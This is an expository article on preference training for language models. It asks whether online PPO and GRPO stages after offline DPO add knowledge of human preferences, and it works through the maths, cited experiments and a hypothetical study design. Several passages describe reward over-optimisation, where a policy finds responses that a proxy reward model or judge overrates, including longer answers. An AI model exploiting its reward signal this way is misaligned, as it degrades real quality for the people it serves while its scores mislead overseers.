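# Do online training stages after DPO capture preferences that offline DPO misses?

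## How models are trained on preferences, offline and online

In preference training, a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. All training after that is called post-training, and preference training is a large part of it. Developers mainly use two kinds of method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. Reinforcement learning methods, of which PPO and GRPO are the best known, have the model write new answers during training and adjust it according to how those answers score. Many developers run DPO first and then add a reinforcement learning stage, but it is far from obvious what the model learns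 about people's preferences in the later stage that it could not have learned in the earlier one.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a range of prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so developers also collect preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, the one a judge preferred (the chosen response, $y_w$) and the other one (the rejected response, $y_l$). The judge may be a person or another AI system.

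To train its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts and the comparison data about 33,000. For each comparison prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

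A preference label is therefore noisy, and the standard mathematical model treats it that way. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

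The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, that response wins about 73% of the time; by 2, about 88%; by 3, about 95%.

This formula uses the same reward function for every judge, so it can only treat disagreement between judges as noise. It also depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so preference pairs can determine how good a response is relative to other responses to the same prompt, but not how good it is in absolute terms.

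### The objective

A language model is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and is usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The tempting answer is to make the policy produce whatever has the highest reward. In practice the developer has only an estimate of the reward, and the estimate is trustworthy only for responses like those the judges saw. So the standard objective adds a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model:

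$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. DPO and the reinforcement learning route share this KL-regularised objective, so it makes sense to ask whether one can achieve something that the other cannot.

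### Training against a reward model

The older route has two steps, and InstructGPT is the standard example of it. The developer begins by fitting a reward model: a copy of the SFT model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a next token. Its loss on a preference pair comes straight from Bradley-Terry,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. The reward model need not match the policy in size. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size was sometimes unstable.

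The policy then trains against the reward model. Because text is discrete, the developer cannot differentiate the reward directly through sampled text, and uses reinforcement learning instead. The policy generates a response, and the reward model scores it. The update then makes the tokens of that response more likely if it scores higher than expected, and less likely if it scores lower. The advantage, $A$, is the actual score minus the expected score.

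Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one recipe for these updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, well before anyone used it to train a chatbot. It alternates between sampling from the policy and taking several optimisation steps on the samples. The risk in taking several steps is that the policy lurches too far on the strength of one batch. PPO guards against this by tracking, for each token, the ratio $\rho_t$ between its probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it, and by maximising

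$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops increasing once the probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops increasing once the probability falls below 0.08. This clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled scores so that 0 was the level of a random policy and 1 was the best result on each task. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

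To estimate the expected reward, PPO trains another network, the value model, which predicts the eventual reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. InstructGPT's version of PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward at each token. The prompts for this stage, about 31,000 in total, had no human labels, so anything the policy learned about the labellers' tastes during PPO came through the reward model.

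### GRPO and the group average

The value model is a burden. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has an awkward job, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response while the value model must produce an estimate at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each, and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

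$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first and last are right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting the mean (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.5) gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. The update pushes the probability of each token up in the correct answers and down, with equal weight, in the wrong ones. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only the first answer were right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer would get +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

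When all four rewards are equal, each one equals the group average, so the group gives no signal. The formula as written then divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator so that the advantages are zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. GRPO learns from contrasts between responses to one prompt, much as DPO learns from preference pairs.

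Dividing by the standard deviation makes a near-tie push the policy as hard as a clear win. Rewards of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 also produce advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) omits the division from its GRPO formula and defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, which gives ±0.5 for the clear case and ±0.01 for the near-tie. The rest of GRPO follows PPO, including clipping, except that the KL penalty is in the loss instead of the reward. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question. Both *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* drop the KL penalty to encourage exploration, but training without it no longer optimizes the objective that DPO and InstructGPT share.

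The score in the maths example involves no preferences. It is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking whether a final answer matches a reference answer or whether code passes its tests. Lanchantin and colleagues use a tool that recognises 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, and they exclude problems that call for a proof, since matching answers cannot verify one. GRPO's formula does not require verifiable rewards, although the method has become closely associated with them. The original GRPO experiments used a reward model, although its training labels came from checks of correctness. GRPO works the same way with a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

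### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from a fact about the KL-regularised objective: for any given reward, one can write down the best policy exactly. It is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by an exponential of its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy is about 2.7 times as likely to give the better one when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it means summing over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can use this formula directly.

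Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Solve it for the reward, and the result is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, both responses answer the same prompt, and so the troublesome $Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that contains only the policy and the reference. The place of the reward is now taken by the implicit reward of a response,

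$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, records how much more likely the policy $\pi_\theta$ has made the response than the reference did. With $\hat r_w$ for the chosen response and $\hat r_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss on a preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big),$$

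and the developer fits the policy by minimising its average over the dataset, in the same way as one would fit a reward model. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. The sigmoid and the logarithm are the ones from the reward model's loss. The reference policy in the denominator does the work of the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets how large a change in probability it takes to express a given strength of preference.

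At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference, so both implicit rewards for a preference pair are zero, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If, after some updates, the policy gives the chosen response 148 times its original probability and the rejected response 1/148 of its own, the log-ratios are +5 and −5. Factors this large can come from small changes at each token, because the changes multiply and a response may run to hundreds of tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are then +0.5 and −0.5, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

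The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The weight was 0.5 at the start and is 0.27 after the updates just described. It would be 0.73 if the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that the text can degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it also falls when both become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls faster. No third response appears directly in the loss.

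DPO does not require the policy to generate text during training. The developer needs only the policy, a frozen reference model and a file of preference pairs, whereas PPO in its usual form also needs a reward model and a value model, and must generate text throughout. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two approaches produce equally good policies under strong assumptions: unlimited data, exact optimisation, and a reward model and policy that are both flexible enough to represent the right answer.

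### What "online" and "offline" run together

The common description of DPO as offline and of PPO and GRPO as online combines at least three choices, which a developer can largely make separately. These are the loss function, where the responses come from, and who or what judges them. *DeepSeekMath* breaks training methods down in much the same way. It describes every method as changing the log-probabilities of some responses by some coefficient. The methods differ in where the responses come from, where the reward comes from, and how the reward is turned into the coefficient.

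| Method | Loss function | Source of the responses | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO loss on pairs | A fixed set, from the SFT model or from other models | Labels fixed before training: people, an AI judge, a reward model or a correctness check |
| Online DPO | DPO loss on pairs | The current policy | Labels made during training, usually by a reward model, an AI judge or a correctness check |
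| PPO | Clipped objective with a value model | The current policy, or a copy a few updates old | Usually a reward model; a correctness check is possible |
| GRPO | Clipped objective with group-relative advantages | Groups of responses from the current policy | A reward model or a correctness check |

DPO, usually associated with offline training, can also be run online because its loss does not depend on how the responses were produced. A developer can sample several responses to a prompt from the policy, score them, form a pair and immediately apply the ordinary DPO loss. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues score the responses with a ready-made reward model and use the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. For maths, they pick one correct and one incorrect response at random, and skip the prompt if the responses are all correct or all incorrect.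 Apart from the loss, this method is very close to GRPO.

Training can also fall between offline and online. Lanchantin and colleagues define $s$ as the number of training steps between updates of the response-writing model to the latest weights. With $s = 1$, every batch comes from the current policy, and training is online. With $s = \infty$, the starting model writes all the responses in advance, and training is offline. Values in between, such as 5, 10 or 100, make training semi-online. GRPO allows less choice of $s$ than DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues kept their GRPO runs at $s = 1$ because the argument that justifies PPO's use of slightly stale samples does not carry over to an advantage for the whole response.

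"On-policy" and "off-policy" are easily confused with "online" and "offline". In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "on-policy" for training on responses that the current model has written and "off-policy" for training on anything else. They note that in the wider reinforcement learning literature, "online" usually means that training keeps gathering fresh interaction, while "offline" means that it works from a fixed dataset. Training on a steady supply of new answers from a stronger model would therefore be online but off-policy. Training on a fixed set of the SFT model's own answers is offline, but it is fully on-policy at the first step and becomes less so as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues had this kind of dataset in mind when they introduced DPO, with pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy and then labelled by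 people. They also allowed for reusing public datasets whose responses came from another model, in which case they suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses so that the reference policy at least resembles the source of the data.

The source of the judgements gets the least attention of the three, though it may matter most for a question about preference knowledge. A developer with 50,000 human comparisons can run DPO on them directly. She can also fit a reward model to them and use it to label new responses from the policy, which produces many more labelled pairs but no new human preferences. Or she can pay people to compare the new responses, or download a reward model that another group fitted to different judgements. All of these except the plain DPO run could be called online training, but only the last two add preferences she did not already have. These cases can blend in practice.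 For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected most of its comparisons on responses from SFT models, but some on responses from models already trained with PPO.

So when a PPO model beats a DPO model, the result alone does not show which of the three differences was responsible. The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues are easier to interpret than most because the offline and online runs use the same reward model or correctness check to label responses.

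### The usual order of stages

Developers who use both kinds of method tend to start with SFT, then use offline DPO, then online reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name it introduced. This order makes practical sense because SFT supplies a reference policy that already writes passable answers, DPO improves it without generating any text, and the compute-heavy online stage comes once the policy's own samples are worth scoring. According to Zhao and colleagues, the two kinds of training also have different roles: training on outside data can teach a model responses it would hardly ever have produced, while training on its own samples corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

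Training stages after DPO often improve scores, but this doesn't show that they improve the model's knowledge of what people prefer. In a recipe like that of *Tülu 3*, the last stage rewards correct answers, which people no doubt like, but the score doesn't use any preference judgements. If a developer instead scores the last stage with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs used for DPO, it is unclear where any further knowledge of preferences would come from.

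## What it means for a training stage to add preference knowledge

Suppose a developer runs DPO on 50,000 human comparisons, adds an online stage, and finds that people now like the model's answers better. The online stage may have taught the model something about what people want, but that could be true in several ways, each requiring different evidence.

Testing whether an online stage adds preference knowledge requires a fixed group of people whose preferences count and a set of prompts that neither stage trained on. The online stage adds preference knowledge if it brings the model closer to those people's judgements on those prompts than DPO alone could have. The fair comparison is therefore with the best DPO run the developer can manage, which may not be the checkpoint that the online stage started from. If that checkpoint came from a run that used a bad value of $\beta$ or stopped too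 early, almost any further training will help, and the improvement doesn't show what DPO misses.

### Three readings of the claim

On the new-judgements reading, the online stage helps because it uses judgements that DPO never saw, such as those used to train a downloaded reward model. Testing this mostly requires a record of where every label came from, plus an experiment in which the developer also gives DPO the additional judgements. If offline DPO on the enlarged dataset does equally well, the additional judgements were enough to produce the improvement, and online training wasn't necessary.

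On the extraction reading, both stages use the same 50,000 comparisons, but the online stage extracts more information about preferences from them. This is possible because a finite set of comparisons does not determine which of two unseen answers is better, so any method has to generalise, and two methods may generalise differently. To support this reading, a developer would have to show that a reward model fitted to the comparisons predicts preferences between new pairs of answers more accurately than the DPO model does, and that the policy trained against that reward model produces better answers as a result.

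On the generation reading, the DPO model can already rank better answers above worse ones but does not write the better ones often enough. Online training changes what the model writes by making it use preference knowledge it already had, so strictly speaking the stage adds none. The evidence for this reading would be correct rankings before the online stage and better responses after it.

A model can learn to rank responses correctly without learning to generate correct ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this with an extreme case in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used the DPO loss to train a one-billion-parameter model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. Each training pair contained one valid route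 and one invalid route. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the model did not generate a single valid route, even for the networks it had trained on.

They also proved why this is possible. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so if the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need about 45 million attempts to find one.

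Online training would probably not help that model either, because the reward can't reinforce valid routes that the policy never samples. The generation reading is more plausible for ordinary requests, where the model sometimes writes the better answer and could learn to write it more often.

### Why the judgements have to be the same

In a same-label comparison, the offline and online methods start from the same preference judgements. The offline arm runs DPO on the pairs, while the online arm fits a reward model to them and trains the policy against that model. If the online arm performs better, new judgements cannot be the reason, but extraction and generation remain possible explanations. Without this control, any improvement might come from additional judgements, and no later measurement can rule that out.

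Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, provide a template for the design. They used one large preference model in place of human judges to relabel a dataset, gave the relabelled pairs to both the online and offline arms, and then used the same preference model to judge the results.

The control can fail in two ways. If the reward model is built on a larger or better-trained language model than the policy, it has extra information about what people like from pretraining, so the online arm gets more than the 50,000 comparisons. Extra unlabelled prompts contain no judgements, but they let the online arm train on requests that aren't in the DPO arm's data. In a clean experiment, the policy and the reward model start from the same checkpoint and both arms use the same prompts.

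### Ranking accuracy

Separating extraction from generation requires measuring what a model can rank. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs, ideally held-out ones, in which a model ranks the preferred response first. Researchers calculate it in two ways, and the choice matters a lot. One compares the probabilities of the two responses, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The other compares their implicit rewards, which measure how much each probability has changed relative to the reference policy.

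Suppose the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and DPO reduces that ratio to 10. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still more likely to write the rejected response.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared probabilities, on the grounds that people sample from the policy and not from a ratio. They took public models that had already been through preference training and tested them on about 1,000 pairs from each of several common datasets. Most scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, they also worked out how well each model would do if its training objective had been optimised perfectly:

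$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the proportion of raters who prefer the chosen response. If 73% prefer it and $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly 20,000. That is enough to correct most mistakes in the reference policy, though not all of them.

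| Model | Ranking accuracy | Median ideal accuracy | Ranking accuracy, adjusted for length | Median ideal accuracy, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 percentage points. Scores of 40% are worse than guessing, probably in large part because people usually prefer the longer response, while every extra token lowers a response's probability. Gemma and Llama 2 Chat, which were trained with reinforcement learning, rank responses no better than the two DPO models. The four models were trained on different data, so this is only weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that an online stage corrects rankings.

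Chen and colleagues then used DPO to train three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They report that at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss still fell, mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

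DPO can fit a preference well and still leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. Let $c$ be the log of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen response's under the reference policy. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on it falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For responses of several hundred tokens, $c = 50$ is not unusual. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must then fall from 0.69 to below 0.007. A loss of 0.13 corresponds to a predicted preference of 88% for the chosen response, which is a success by the standards of DPO training. At that loss, the rejected response is still about ten trillion times as likely as the chosen one.

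So the paper's title is slightly too strong. A model can fail Chen and colleagues' test on a pair whose preference it has plainly learned, because the result depends on both what DPO taught it and what the reference policy already favoured. The implicit reward is a better measure of what the model has learned, but it can overstate how much the model's behaviour has improved. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the DPO loss is a sound way to improve accuracy measured by implicit reward, but warn that such accuracy does not establish better responses.

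Later measurements with the implicit reward are more encouraging. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons labelled by an AI judge. The implicit reward was right on 64.6% of held-out pairs, while ordinary reward models, built from the same language models and trained on the same data, were right on 75.2%. That gap is the kind of evidence needed to support the extraction reading, but it was measured on reward models, not on policies trained against them.

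No method should reach 100%, because people disagree. Wills and colleagues define the ceiling as the share of judges in the majority on each pair, averaged over all pairs. For judges who agree as often as InstructGPT's labellers did, the ceiling would be about 84% if every pair were equally contentious.

### Win rate, new prompts and opinions

Ranking accuracy has a more basic weakness, which is that the pairs may contain nothing the model would ever write. Win rate avoids this. The model and a fixed comparison model both answer each prompt, and a judge picks the better answer:

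$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\, \big].$$

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that win rate is the only evaluation, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, that meets two conditions. A model that always gives one answer must score higher the more people prefer that answer, and each answer must count in proportion to how often the model gives it. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition.

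This is a good argument for using win rate to judge a model's output, but it doesn't show that win rate measures knowledge. A win rate shows how often the judge preferred the model's answers. It doesn't show why, and it depends on the choice of prompts, comparison model and judge.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can also move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues tracked a model of 2.8 billion parameters during DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at each point. Both measures rose while the model stayed close to the reference policy, but as it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising and win rate fell. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a related result. DPO improved the fit to held-out preferences in every setting, but its effect on the generated text depended on the starting point. After fine-tuning on human answers, DPO made the model's responses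 less like human ones in all four settings, while without that fine-tuning it made them more like human ones in three of the four. Similarity to human answers doesn't measure whether people prefer a response, but the result shows that a ranking score is a poor guide to the direction in which a model's writing has moved.

Neither measure is very informative about kinds of prompt it doesn't cover. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models scored higher than the implicit reward on ordinary held-out chat pairs, but lower on maths and code pairs (62.1% against 72.0%). When they trained on maths instead, both kinds scored about 97% on held-out maths pairs and barely above 50% on chat and code. A claim that online training captures preferences that DPO misses should therefore specify the kind of prompt.

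Some researchers instead ask a model for its opinions and compare its answers with a population's. This covers values that rarely come up in requests for help, though a model's stated opinions may have little to do with how it handles such requests.

### What can pass for preference knowledge

Length is the most familiar false positive, because preferred responses tend to be longer and a model can win more often just by writing more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted reward best for the smallest models and for those kept closest to the reference policy during training. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature available. They also cite earlier work in which DPO responses kept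 getting longer after their win rate had stopped improving.

Length complicates the comparison because people sometimes want a fuller answer, and then a longer response reflects a real preference. But DPO can learn that preference too. If an online stage wins only because its responses are longer, it hasn't captured any preference that a DPO run tuned to the same length would miss.

The judge can also make the results misleading. Chen and colleagues note that language models used as judges have biases of their own and often fail to detect when a response violates its instructions. The risk is greater when the judge and the reward model share a base model or a source of training labels. If both overlook the same flaw, training will produce responses with that flaw and the judge will rate them highly. Human judges avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and their verdicts depend on who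 they are.

Gains in correctness are real improvements, but they should be counted separately from gains in preference knowledge. A model that solves more maths problems will win more comparisons on maths prompts, whether or not it has learned anything about tone, caution or how much detail people want. DPO could hardly have missed the preference for right answers over wrong ones.

An online run may also end up much further from the reference policy than the DPO run, and its higher win rate may reflect only that extra distance. Running each method at many settings and comparing the best result of each is safer than matching the two runs on KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. They found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-$n$ sampling, which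 draws $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, for a similar amount of improvement. A policy can also move a long way in directions unrelated to reward.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy trains against an imperfect score for too long, and the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure levels off and then falls.

Measuring this with people would require an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues simulated the people. They took a reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores, the "gold" scores, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against the proxies. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under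 reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to be fitted. If $a$ is three times $b$, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and is back where it started by about 400. The proxy score, meanwhile, shows no sign of trouble.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. In their setup, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Random error in the proxy cannot fully explain a falling gold score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, selecting for high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though more slowly than the proxy score. A falling gold score means that the policy has found responses that the proxy systematically overrates.

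Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method at seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the curve well. Runs with the loosest constraint did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The decline was worst for the smallest model, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline.

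None of the training statistics revealed this. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

Over-optimisation can make an online stage seem to achieve more than it does. A DPO run trained past its peak will lose to almost any other policy, which makes it easy to underrate DPO. It is also easy to overrate the online stage if the evaluation uses a score close to the one the policy was trained against.

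Newer work has found the same weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the strength of the policy it produces, a discrepancy that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), several experiments have found that more accurate reward models do not necessarily lead to stronger policies. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 between the two, depending on the benchmark. On one of these benchmarks, the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that leaves little room for a correlation. But a score that also considered the reward models' written reasons had a 0.95 correlation with policy strength on that benchmark, so the reward models did differ in ways that their accuracy scores didn't reflect.

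*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a more accurate reward model improves PPO only up to a point. PPO gave poor results with the weakest reward models, but results were about equally good with all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the paper's benchmark. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. For the extraction reading, this means that a reward model's ten-point lead on held-out pairs does not guarantee a better policy.

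### A worked example

Suppose the developer with 50,000 comparisons finds that her best DPO model wins 52% of the time against a fixed comparison model on 1,000 new prompts. She then downloads a popular reward model and runs GRPO against it, and the win rate rises to 60%.

She should look at the labels first, because the downloaded reward model learned from half a million comparisons that DPO never saw. She fits her own reward model to her 50,000 pairs, starting from the same checkpoint as DPO, and repeats the online stage. This gives a win rate of 57%, so three of the eight points depended on either other people's judgements or the downloaded model's better starting point. To find out whether those three points also depended on online training, she can use the downloaded model to label a fixed set of responses and run DPO on them.

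A gain of five points remains. The win rate rose from 52% to 64% on the 300 of her 1,000 prompts that have answers a program can check, so it must have risen from 52% to 54% on the other 700. With 700 prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by two points. She would need around 5,000 prompts without a checkable answer to be reasonably confident that a difference of this size is real.

Suppose she collects them and the two points hold up. She then compares the online model with a DPO model tuned to write equally long responses. She replaces the AI judge with people, or at least with a model unrelated to her reward model. She also reruns DPO across a range of $\beta$ values and saves checkpoints, in case her "best" DPO model was trained past its peak performance. If the advantage disappears under any of these checks, it was a false positive.

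If it survives them all, she still has to choose between extraction and generation. She samples pairs of responses from the DPO model on new prompts, has people label them, and uses these labels only for testing. If her reward model ranks 75% of the pairs correctly and the DPO model's implicit reward ranks 65% correctly, extraction is the better explanation. If both rank 75% correctly, DPO learned as much from the comparisons as the reward model did, and generation is more likely. The online model's own rankings would be poor evidence for either explanation, because Tang and colleagues found that online training can improve what a model writes without improving how it ranks.

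Another experiment directly tests whether the DPO model already has the knowledge that online training appears to add. She draws 16 responses to each prompt from the DPO model and keeps the one with the highest implicit reward. This requires no further training or new judgements. If the selected responses do as well against the comparison model as the online model's responses do, the DPO model already had the knowledge but was failing to use it when generating responses.

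## The argument that online training cannot add information

When an online stage starts from the same comparisons as DPO, there is reason to doubt that it can learn anything more about what people want, because nobody asks people for any further judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) presents this argument as central to a puzzle, since the online stage still helped in the paper's experiments.

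### The premises

Suppose a developer has 50,000 preference comparisons. Refitting her reward model to them adds no human judgements, and neither does sampling new responses from the policy. The reward model's scores for those responses are predictions based on the original comparisons.

The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, makes the argument precise. Let $P$ stand for people's preferences, $D$ for the labelled comparisons, and $M$ for any model that the developer computes from $D$ without going back to people. Then

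$$I(P; M) \le I(P; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The starting checkpoint also contains information about people, from pretraining, so the inequality limits only what preference training can add to a given checkpoint.

A comparison records a choice between two responses, which is at most one bit. The dataset's 50,000 comparisons therefore contain at most 50,000 bits about preferences, or roughly six kilobytes. If the reward model then labels ten million new pairs, its labels still contain no more than those six kilobytes of information about the preferences.

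Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling isn't necessary in principle. Given a reward model, one could calculate the optimal policy by working backwards from every possible finished response. For text, this calculation is too large to carry out, so sampling serves as a practical substitute.

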